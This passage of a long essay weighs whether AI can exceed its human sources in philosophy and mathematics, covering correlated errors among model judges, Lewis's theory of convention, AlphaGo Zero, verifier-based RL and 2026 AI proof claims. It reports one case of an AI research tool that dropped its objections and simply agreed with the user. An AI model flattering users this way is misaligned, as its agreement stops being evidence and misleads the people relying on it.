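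*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 130 models and also finds that mistakes become more similar as ability rises. Newer models continue the pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and checked their choices against reference answers. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of comparisons, they averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

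The leading models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the small models, so a mixed panel provided more independent evidence. But the small models were weaker judges, and on the first set of comparisons the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote did not always select that answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. The human figures come from different questions, and an event that surprises everyone makes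 even good forecasters err together, so the difference between models and humans may be smaller than these figures suggest.

Combining models can still help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), two methods that learned how to combine several models' forecasts beat every individual model on 94 questions, mainly by exploiting differences in the models' patterns of error. A prediction market did better than any of the models. More importantly for philosophy, the two methods learned from questions whose outcomes were known. Without such outcomes, nobody can tell which model's dissent deserves extra weight. Shulman's proposal to use checkable questions to compare AIs that reason in different ways is one attempt to solve this problem.

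### Slips and shared mistakes

Averaging should be good at removing mistakes that philosophers make individually, such as misstating an opponent's view, confusing a necessary condition with a sufficient one, or overlooking a case in a list. Most other writers on the same point don't make the same mistake, so a model's most likely continuation leaves it out. The benefit could be large in long arguments. A philosopher who makes a mistake at 2% of the steps gets through a 20-step argument without one about 67% of the time. At 0.1% per step, that rises to 98%. A model that reasoned this reliably would be better than its sources at one part of philosophy without needing any new ideas.

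Averaging preserves a mistake if most of the writers learned it from the same source, or if it comes from an intuition that nearly everyone has. A mistake limited to one school of thought may survive if that school has written a lot. Averaging also can't supply an objection that nobody has raised, and it gives very little weight to one that a single person has just thought of. For example, many of Gardner's readers defended the rule that Nozick had already given up. A vote among them would have upheld it, and a model that learned from their letters and gave the most likely answer would have defended it too, even if one letter had described the man with two possible fathers.

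## Building new arguments out of existing ones

The second reply to the imitation ceiling is that a model can combine ideas that no single writer has put together, rather than just average its sources. A person has time to read only a small fraction of what exists on ethics, economics, physics and law, while a model trains on a large part of it. If a good argument needs one idea from economics and another from the philosophy of language, a model could be the first to combine them, even though people had already written down both.

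### How David Lewis borrowed from game theory

Philosophers have often made progress by building new arguments out of existing ones. One example starts from the fact that language is conventional. Nothing about the sound "cow" suits it to cows, and French speakers use "vache" instead. But a convention sounds like an agreement, and people without a language could hardly have met to agree on one. Bertrand Russell joked about a parliament of speechless elders deciding to call a cow a cow. W. V. Quine doubted that calling something a convention adds anything if nobody ever agreed to it.

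In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis answered them with a tool from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Nine years earlier, the economist Thomas Schelling had written about coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and care much less about how they fit. One of Lewis's examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call didn't resume. The table gives each person 1 if they reconnect and 0 if they don't.

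| | Called person rings back | Called person waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Caller rings back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Caller waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable, meaning that neither person can do better by changing what they do while the other carries on. It doesn't much matter which of the two a town settles on. Once people notice that the original caller usually rings back, everyone has a reason to follow that pattern, because they expect everyone else to. Nobody has to propose the rule or agree to it. Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, where some other regularity would have served about as well. Speakers who want to be understood have the same kind of problem with words, so a language can be conventional even if its speakers never met to agree on what the words mean.

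Lewis found a piece of reasoning about bargaining and military strategy and restated it as a general pattern of interests and expectations. He then applied that pattern to a problem in another field. Checking whether anything in the new field broke the parallel took years. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has any alternative, as an isolated community might with its language. In the same year Lewis revised his definition of convention, partly because a listener who trusts a speaker forms a belief, and people don't form beliefs because they would prefer to.

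### A white shoe and a black raven

Language models are well equipped for the first step. In *Ravens and robots*, the economist John Quiggin, who blogs as John Q (2026), describes how much further one of them got when he was working on a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", which a white shoe seems to support. So a white shoe should also support the claim that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written on the puzzle accept this, but say the support is tiny.

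A small calculation shows why they say so. Suppose the world contains a million non-black things that aren't ravens, and you want to know whether all ravens are black or exactly one is white. You pick a non-black thing at random, and it is not a raven. This was certain to happen if all ravens are black, and had a probability of 1,000,000 in 1,000,001 if one is white, so your observation favours "all black" by about one part in a million. John Q gave a counterexample in which the world contains one raven and one shoe whose colours are independent, so you learn nothing about the raven from the colour of the shoe.

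He put this to Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the literature and writes reports. According to its output, the statistician I. J. Good had published a more complicated version in the 1960s, which had not settled the dispute. The output also included a defence of the mainstream view vigorous enough to make him refine his own, and references from a part of the field he didn't know well. After that, its output switched to agreeing with his position, "as is usual with LLMs", in his words.

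His final view was that Hempel had wanted something impossible, a way to judge probabilities without any model of the world. He reached it by analogy with vector autoregression, a forecasting method popular in economics in the 1980s. Its supporters presented it as free of theory, but its results depended on assumptions about how the variables enter the calculation. Drawing this analogy was the same kind of move as Lewis's, and the person made it, while the model did the searching and some of the checking. By the end, the model gave way so readily that its agreement was little evidence that he was right.

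One conversation with one system is weak evidence about what models can do, and Noichl's low ratings for transfer were of 2024 models. In the experiment with simulated experts, models combined two experts' facts far more reliably when they wrote out the intermediate step, which gives some idea of the mechanism. If the same is true of arguments, a model is more likely to connect two literatures when it writes out its reasoning than when it answers immediately. Lewis's second step, restating the borrowed argument in abstract terms, is an intermediate step of this kind.

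### Eighteen million pairs

A. B. Jimenez-Cordero gave a strong version of the case for recombination in an August 2026 comment on *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports that featured Kaufman's attack on philosophers' use of AI. Philosophers may never learn which theory of mind is true, he argued, but they do build up knowledge of which arguments fail and why. He called much of their work "combinatorial mapping", in which they try one kind of objection after another against a claim until something works, or vary a theory to see which old problems the new version avoids. He expects AI to become superhuman at this because the process is largely mechanical and people are held back by the number of combinations.

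Noichl's map of the philosophy of AI contains 6,059 positions, which can be combined into about 18 million pairs. A philosopher who spent an hour on each pair would need more than 9,000 working years to consider them all.

But the size of the search also makes the fourth step harder. Suppose, using made-up rates, that one pair in 10,000 contains a good new argument, or about 1,800 pairs in all. A judge who recognises all of these but wrongly passes 1% of the rest would approve about 185,000 pairs, 99% of them worthless. If the judge wrongly passed only one in a million, about 18 bad arguments would get through. Mathematicians can use a judge this strict, since a proof checker almost never passes a bad proof. In philosophy, the judge would be either a person, who can't read 18 million arguments, or another model. A mathematician who works in AI said in the same discussion that, as far as he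 knew, models are about as good at evaluating informal writing as they are at producing it. If so, a model that searches widely will produce good arguments that are hard to find among the bad ones.

Some results of such a search are easier to check than others. Another commenter suggested that AI is unlikely to reveal which big theory is true but could find many smaller truths, such as that a theory has a consequence nobody expected, or that two minor views are incompatible. Nozick's case of the man with two possible fathers, for example, exposed an unexpected consequence of a popular rule. A model can sometimes write such a result as a formal proof, which a program can then check.

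### Inside the convex hull

Some critics deny that a model could ever take the third step if nobody had taken it before. They think models can only interpolate, or fill in between the examples they learned from. In line with this view, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, define a task as beyond a model's reach if it requires extrapolation outside the "convex hull" of the training text, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't encode, or information from after the training text ends.

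The convex hull of a set of points is everything you can reach by taking weighted averages of them. For pins on a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all. The claim is less precise than it sounds, because texts aren't points. You have to choose a way of turning texts into numbers before you can say whether an argument lies inside the hull.

One simple way is to give every position in the text a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the word that appears there. Every text is then a corner of a very large cube. No corner of a cube is an average of other corners, so any text not in the training collection lies outside the hull. By this standard, a model extrapolates whenever it writes an ordinary sentence that nobody has written before.

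Researchers could instead use the long lists of numbers by which a network represents text internally. These also tend to put new examples outside the hull, because such lists have so many entries. Suppose each example consists of $d$ independent numbers drawn from the standard bell curve, and the training set holds $N$ of them. Take a new example and look along the direction from the centre to it. If every training example falls short of it in that direction, every average of them does too, and the new example is outside. So it can be inside only if at least one training example reaches as far. For a new example at distance $r$, the chance that a given training example reaches as far is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-r^2/2}$. Averaged over the possible distances, the factor $e^{-r^2/2}$ comes to exactly $2^{-d/2}$, so

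$$P(\text{inside}) \le \frac{N}{2}\, 2^{-d/2}.$$

With 100 numbers per example and ten trillion training examples, the chance that a new example falls inside the hull is less than half a percent. With 1,000 numbers, the chance is practically zero, and large language models use thousands.

Real data are less evenly spread than this, so the formula is only a guide. But Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021, from theory and from experiments on collections of images, that with more than about 100 dimensions a new example almost never falls inside the hull. They concluded that whether examples fall inside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a system generalises, since systems that work well are nearly always handling examples outside it. A model may still be unable to do what Lewis did, but the fact that a new argument lies outside the hull is no reason to think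 so, because routine paraphrases lie outside it too.

Kimuya and colleagues tested their idea by asking a model to generate measurements from a short circuit with diodes in it. The model wrote a script to produce the data, once from basic ratings and once with the full experimental procedure, and the researchers compared both sets with real measurements. In the generated data, voltage, current and resistance fitted Ohm's law almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with 6 × 10⁻³ ohms in the laboratory. Real measurements fit less closely because instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own noise. Even with the full procedure, the generated readings all stayed below 0.3 volts and missed the range in which the diodes change the circuit's behaviour.

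A good physicist would not have made the second mistake. But no physicist could write down a particular circuit's readings without measuring them, so the experiment mostly shows that a model without a laboratory lacks experimental results. Much of philosophy doesn't need such results. Bentham's Bulldog counts this as a reason for optimism, since nobody needs a physical experiment to work out the right answer to Newcomb's problem.

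We could apply the condition to philosophy only if we could say in advance which reasoning the model's correlations don't encode. If a model trained only on text written by 1968 had come up with Lewis's account of convention, which he published in 1969, a defender of the definition could say that its training must have encoded the reasoning after all.

A commenter on Leiter Reports made a looser version of the claim, that models produce "statistically average texts". He quoted the ninth-century Chinese poet Du Mu, who wrote that nobody can predict every direction a ball will roll on a table, only that it won't leave the table. The word "average" is wrong, because training rewards a model for matching the particular writer. Standard models also give every possible next token a probability above zero, so the table includes every text that anyone could write, even Lewis's book. The dispute is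 over how likely a model is to write something good that no one has written, and settling it requires an experiment.

### Training only on older text

A researcher could train a model only on text from before an idea appeared, then see whether the model reaches the idea. Lewis's account of convention would make a good test, because Russell's joke, Quine's doubts and Schelling's coordination problems had all been in print for years by the end of 1968. The researcher could train a model on text up to that date and ask it how language can be conventional if nobody ever agreed to it. If the model answered with something like Lewis's account, it would have recombined existing ideas in a way that first took a very able philosopher. This would be strong evidence against the claim that models can't go beyond the combinations already in their sources.

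The main difficulty is keeping later text out. A modern edition of an old book may have an introduction that discusses Lewis, and a library scan of that edition may carry the date of the original printing. If only 0.01% of a ten-billion-token training collection is wrongly dated, that is a million tokens, roughly the length of seven academic books, which could easily explain the idea several times over. Post-training can also leak the idea, because the people who write the demonstrations and rate the answers may have learned about conventions from Lewis.

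Even the wording of the question can reveal the answer. A researcher who knows what Lewis did will be tempted to mention coordination, or to ask whether economics has anything to offer. In 1968, choosing to look at economics was a large part of Lewis's achievement. A fairer test would ask about dozens of open problems from that time, including many that game theory doesn't help with, and use judges who don't know which answers later became famous.

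Researchers may also mistake an old idea for a new one. Two centuries before Lewis, David Hume described two men rowing a boat who keep time with each other without having promised to. A model that gave the rowers as its answer would be retrieving Hume's example. To match Lewis, it would have to supply the general pattern, with its stable alternatives and mutual expectations. John Q would have made the same mistake about his own argument if Deep Research hadn't turned up Good's earlier work.

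If the model failed, it would be hard to tell why. Far less digitized text exists from before 1969 than from the web era, so a model trained on it would be generally weaker than current ones. Researchers would need to check that it could explain Schelling's and Quine's arguments separately. If it couldn't, its failure to combine them wouldn't show whether it could combine arguments it understood.

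A cheaper version uses an ordinary model and material that appeared after its training ended. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera's test with GPT-3.5-turbo did this, but the task was to predict survey results, which needs no new idea. The same method would work with recent philosophy papers, but philosophers circulate drafts and give talks for years before they publish, so a paper's idea may have been public before the model's training ended. Researchers would also have to switch off any web search tool.

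### What editors and philosophers have judged

Without such tests, the evidence about new philosophy written by models comes from its readers. In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, submitted it as an experiment, with the journal's knowledge. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts.

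The article shows that a good journal can publish text written mostly by a model. It is weaker evidence that a model can find a new argument, because the thesis and some of the arguments came from a person. Goldstein also did much of the checking, which is the step that recombination makes hardest. Editors judge rigour, interest, clarity and originality together when they decide to publish, so it isn't clear how the article would have scored on each.

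Later that month the journal decided to stop accepting AI-authored content. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, its new policy says that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are few other ways to identify them. This reason concerns careers and would apply even if the papers were excellent. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* has taken the opposite approach. One of its editors, writing in Delo's *Strokovna revija*, reports that it now receives papers that models wrote mostly or entirely, and asks why it should reject one if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the journal's standards.

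Editors who have described the submissions they ordinarily receive are less impressed. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco writes that he has never seen a paper that he thought was good but that looked like AI. The papers that strike him as AI-written go on for pages and say very little, or have other serious problems of substance. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI makes articles sound better, "but the underlying argument isn't quite there".

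These reports can only cover papers that the editors recognised as AI-written. If an editor received 20 good AI papers and 80 bad ones, and recognised only 60 of the bad ones, she could truthfully say that every AI paper she had noticed was bad. Bad papers may well be easier to recognise, because fluent prose with little content is one of the signs people look for. Editors also see only the papers that people choose to submit, and someone who wants a quick publication probably gives the model less help than Goldstein did.

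Blind ratings would avoid part of this problem. Judges would score papers by people and by models without knowing which were which, and would rate the reasoning separately from the prose. The test with imitations of Daniel Dennett was blind, but readers had to identify his answer, not choose the best one. Originality would need a further check, because judges may not recognize an argument that the model took from an obscure article.

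Hiding the author also removes information that readers ordinarily use. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the researchers behind the Dennett test, argues that expert human authorship is evidence that a view is worth thinking about, and better evidence than AI authorship. An expert has limited time and has picked this argument over many others. A model will produce a paper for any thesis on request, so readers learn very little from the fact that the paper exists. Schwitzgebel's point is compatible with the blind ratings, because a model's text can be as good as an expert's even if readers have less reason to open it.

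*A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore set up to measure what AI can do in philosophy in a way that philosophers can see for themselves. Autonomous AI agents may enter, but each entry needs a human custodian who gives a real name and handles the correspondence. On 1 October an agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words, wrote to Weinberg about its difficulty with that rule.

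Competition entries show what models can do at their best, which is what matters for a claim about a ceiling on their ability. But a custodian who generates a hundred essays and submits the best one has made a judgment that the model might not have been able to make. To find out what the model contributed, the organisers would need to know how many drafts each custodian discarded.

Bentham's Bulldog gives the most direct estimate of the general level in the July 2026 guest post for Forethought. His impression is that current models' answers to philosophical questions are somewhere below the level of PhD students or professional philosophers but above that of most undergraduates. He has no ratings to support this and doesn't say how he weighed rigour against style. The estimate also covers answers, not papers. Undergraduates can do very well by explaining other people's arguments clearly,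 but PhD students have to contribute their own, so the estimate puts models just below the level where originality starts to matter.

### Whether better arguments are the point

Kaufman, who started the discussion on Leiter Reports, has an objection that a better score would not answer. He rejects the idea that philosophers accumulate truths and that the source of a truth therefore doesn't matter. Philosophers have disagreed about every major question for millennia, he says, and theories that someone "soundly refuted" keep coming back. He thinks philosophy is much more like literature than science, and that it expresses a particular person's outlook and voice, so the source of an idea is part of its value. He also argues that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which "statistical aggregation software" lacks.

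The point about feelings matters for recombining arguments, because checking a borrowed argument in ethics usually means asking whether its implications for particular cases seem right. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models trained on human text pick up many human intuitions, and that current models already treat pointless intense pain as bad. This reply works for familiar cases, but if an argument has consequences that no writer has considered, a model has to extend the judgments it learned from other cases. People have to extend their intuitions too, but they can also react to the new case directly. Whether models can do anything comparable is an open question, and Kaufman's argument assumes that they can't.

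David Wallace, a philosopher who took part in the discussion, thinks philosophy's record of endless disagreement is a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. Such questions moved into the sciences once people could make steady progress on them. The questions still called philosophical are the ones nobody has yet learned to settle. Kaufman answered that philosophy does make progress, but not the kind many of his colleagues imagine.

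Wallace also asked whether the value of a book like Dennett's *Elbow Room*, on free will, lies in what readers get from it or in the process by which Dennett came to write it. If it lies in the process, AI can't do philosophy, but if it lies in what readers get, AI can do philosophy once it can write a book as good. Wallace is sure that AI can't do this yet and guesses, with little confidence, that it won't soon.

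Another commenter, Mitchell-Yellin, pointed out that the writer and the reader may care about different things. A philosopher may refuse to use AI because she values working out the argument herself, while her readers care only whether the argument is good. Her reason would still hold if models became better than people at philosophy, so whether a model can find arguments that its sources missed matters only to her readers.

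## How AI mathematics went beyond its human examples

It is easier to tell whether an AI has gone beyond its human sources in games and mathematics than in philosophy, because rules determine who won and whether a proof is valid. AI systems have surpassed the best human players at Go, and they now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. In both fields, the systems made their own attempts, and the rules rather than human opinion determined which ones were good.

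### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international Go titles. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that trained without human games, starting from random moves.

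Given a board position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program spends about 0.4 seconds using the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. The move this search picks is usually much better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the program applies the rules of Go to determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the search's choice and its estimate is closer to the actual result. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the cycle can repeat. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

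For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. They then tested this network and the self-taught ones on games between professionals.

| | Trained on human games | Self-taught, 3 days | Self-taught, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting who won (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

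The human-trained network was the best at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The self-taught networks were also better at judging who was winning, according to the paper's error figures, although one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

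Those results show that predicting experts well is different from playing well. A network trained to predict professionals' moves has to give a low probability to a move that no professional would play, even if it is the best one. AlphaGo Zero, which was not trained to predict human moves, rediscovered corner sequences that professionals commonly use and later came to choose previously unknown variants over them. The chess models that beat the players they imitated did so mostly by leaving out those players' random blunders, which is a more modest achievement.

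Silver and colleagues suggest that human data may "impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to copy it. Their results show that a system that starts by copying people can pass that ceiling if it then trains by self-play. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, plus human games and hand-designed features, and it beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master. Starting from human games didn't keep Master at the human level. It may have made Master weaker than AlphaGo Zero, though the hand-designed features could also explain the gap.

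Language models resemble Master more than AlphaGo Zero. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so a program with no training gets a useful signal from its first game. A model that chose its words at random would almost never write a valid proof, so it needs to learn from human text before some of its attempts can succeed.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

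*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a language model with a verifier. The researchers' own runs used 128 problems per round.

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, eight in their case. It picks words with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each attempt and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
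3. Training makes the attempts that passed more probable and the ones that failed less probable.
4. The adjusted model makes new attempts at new problems, and the process repeats.

If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes attempt $y$ on problem $x$, and $r$ is the score, training tries to increase the expected score $J(\theta)$. A standard result gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

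$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score on that problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Training on these weights makes the two successful solutions more likely.

Pretraining also raises the log probability of text, but humans wrote all of that text. In this formula, the model generates the text and the verifier determines its weight, so RL can reinforce a method that no demonstration contained.

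If all eight attempts fail, the formula gives every attempt a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts about a third of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, it will succeed in fewer than one in a thousand rounds of eight. The method therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally. The model can still progress to harder problems, because practice on these may make harder ones occasionally solvable.

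### Matching answers and checking proofs

A verifier that compares a model's answers with known ones needs problems that somebody has already solved. It can also reinforce a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had given at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On harder competition problems, the base model had done so for five of six and the RL-trained model for four of six.

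A proof checker avoids both problems, so a model can use one to practise on open questions. AI companies mostly use the checker Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tested this approach on open problems because language models' unreliability limits their usefulness in mathematical research.

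In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Justin Asher described how groups used to translate many problems into Lean automatically and then train using search, much as DeepMind had done for Go. In newer systems, a language model learns to write Lean code directly, so it can check each step as it goes.

A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but mistakenly writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes" in the Lean version. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial statement, and a careless reader could announce that the open problem was solved. So someone who understands the problem has to read the statement, though that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

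### New theorems in 2026

AI companies have wrongly claimed new mathematics before. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site means he doesn't know of a solution.

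The claims of 2026 are much larger, and many of them have a proof that a computer can check. The table shows OpenAI's main announcements from August to October.

| Result | Checked in Lean? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science (August) | All ten, by OpenAI's account | Experts found uncited ideas in two of them |
| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | Yes | A team found that the checked proof differs from the written paper |
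| 372 groups of results in 722 manuscripts (6 October) | About 42% of the main results | OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (26 October) | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Experts, including two who proposed it, agreed to review the proof |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions (26 October) | No check reported | OpenAI published the proof for experts to examine |
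| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (26 October) | No check reported | A committee of physicists is reviewing an unpublished proof |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions to the August problems took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's own prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model, which translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI first said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results took ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A theorem that uses someone else's recent idea can still be new, but the model contributed less to those two than the announcement suggested.

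The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether the equations that describe the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's model worked on a solution for about 88 hours, and the company spent another 17 formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem but the paper describes something different. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two proofs.

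Another dispute about the Navier–Stokes result matters more for the imitation ceiling. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Lean can't settle the dispute, because it can show that a proof is valid but not where its ideas came from. If the two mathematicians are right, a large part of the achievement may have been human.

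### The 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results from the same unnamed model. The company had given it roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results that the company judged significant. These fall into 372 groups, so if each group answers one problem, the model produced a result that OpenAI judged significant on about one problem in eleven. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings.

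Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first corrections within two days. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, though Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A Lean check would catch this kind of error.

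More than half of the main results have no such check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Others disagree about the papers' quality, as Infobae reports. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the ones he looked at cited other authors better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks the release began a new era for mathematics.

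Some of the 372 groups may also be less impressive than the word "open" suggests. Mathematicians noted that several questions were so specific that probably nobody at OpenAI had thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. A question that nobody has asked is open, but solving it doesn't show that a model can do what people tried and failed to do. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how hard the solved ones were.

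The best evidence therefore comes from famous problems with formal proofs, and the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may be the clearest example. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT puzzles, in which you set true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each mention at most three variables. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible settings, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows. The hypothesis says that every method must take time that grows exponentially in $n$, even if more slowly than $2^n$. The model found a method whose time grows more slowly than that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

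Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are among the leaders of the group reviewing the proof and are well placed to judge whether the Lean statement expresses the intended claim. OpenAI points out in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* that hundreds of papers have used the hypothesis to argue that particular tasks can't be done much faster. Most researchers believed it, so a model that only predicted expert opinion would have called it probably true. If the proof holds, the model reached the opposite conclusion, and readers can accept it before expert opinion changes.

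The other two announcements of 26 October are harder to assess. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn around in, and mathematicians had previously settled it only for three dimensions or fewer. Yang–Mills theory underlies much of particle physics, and putting it on a rigorous mathematical foundation is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. The physicists reviewing the 1,147-page proof want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, so nobody else can yet judge whether it counts as an example.

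### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

These results show that a system trained first on human text can prove theorems no human had proved. Researchers disagree about which part of the training made this possible. RL might teach a model new ways of reasoning, as self-play did in Go, or it might only make the model more likely to use reasoning it had already learned in pretraining.

Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's $k$ attempts is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when $k = 1$, but a large $k$ shows which problems the model can solve at all.

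Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is almost 100%. After RL, suppose it solves 60 of the problems 70% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen to 42% and its pass@128 has fallen to 60%. RL has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

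The researchers found a milder version of this pattern with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better when $k$ was small, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Verma's small runs had also produced models that did better on first attempts but solved fewer problems over many attempts.

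They also measured how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's answers, and found that these resembled answers the base model already tended to write. This check used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it is suggestive at best. They concluded that current RL methods don't teach fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model's reach limits what these methods can achieve. Training a small model to copy a stronger model's written reasoning did expand the small model's reach.

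The conclusion is about "current" RL, and the researchers left open whether more RL would change the result. When they gave the model 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8, it improved slightly at large $k$, but the base model still overtook it.

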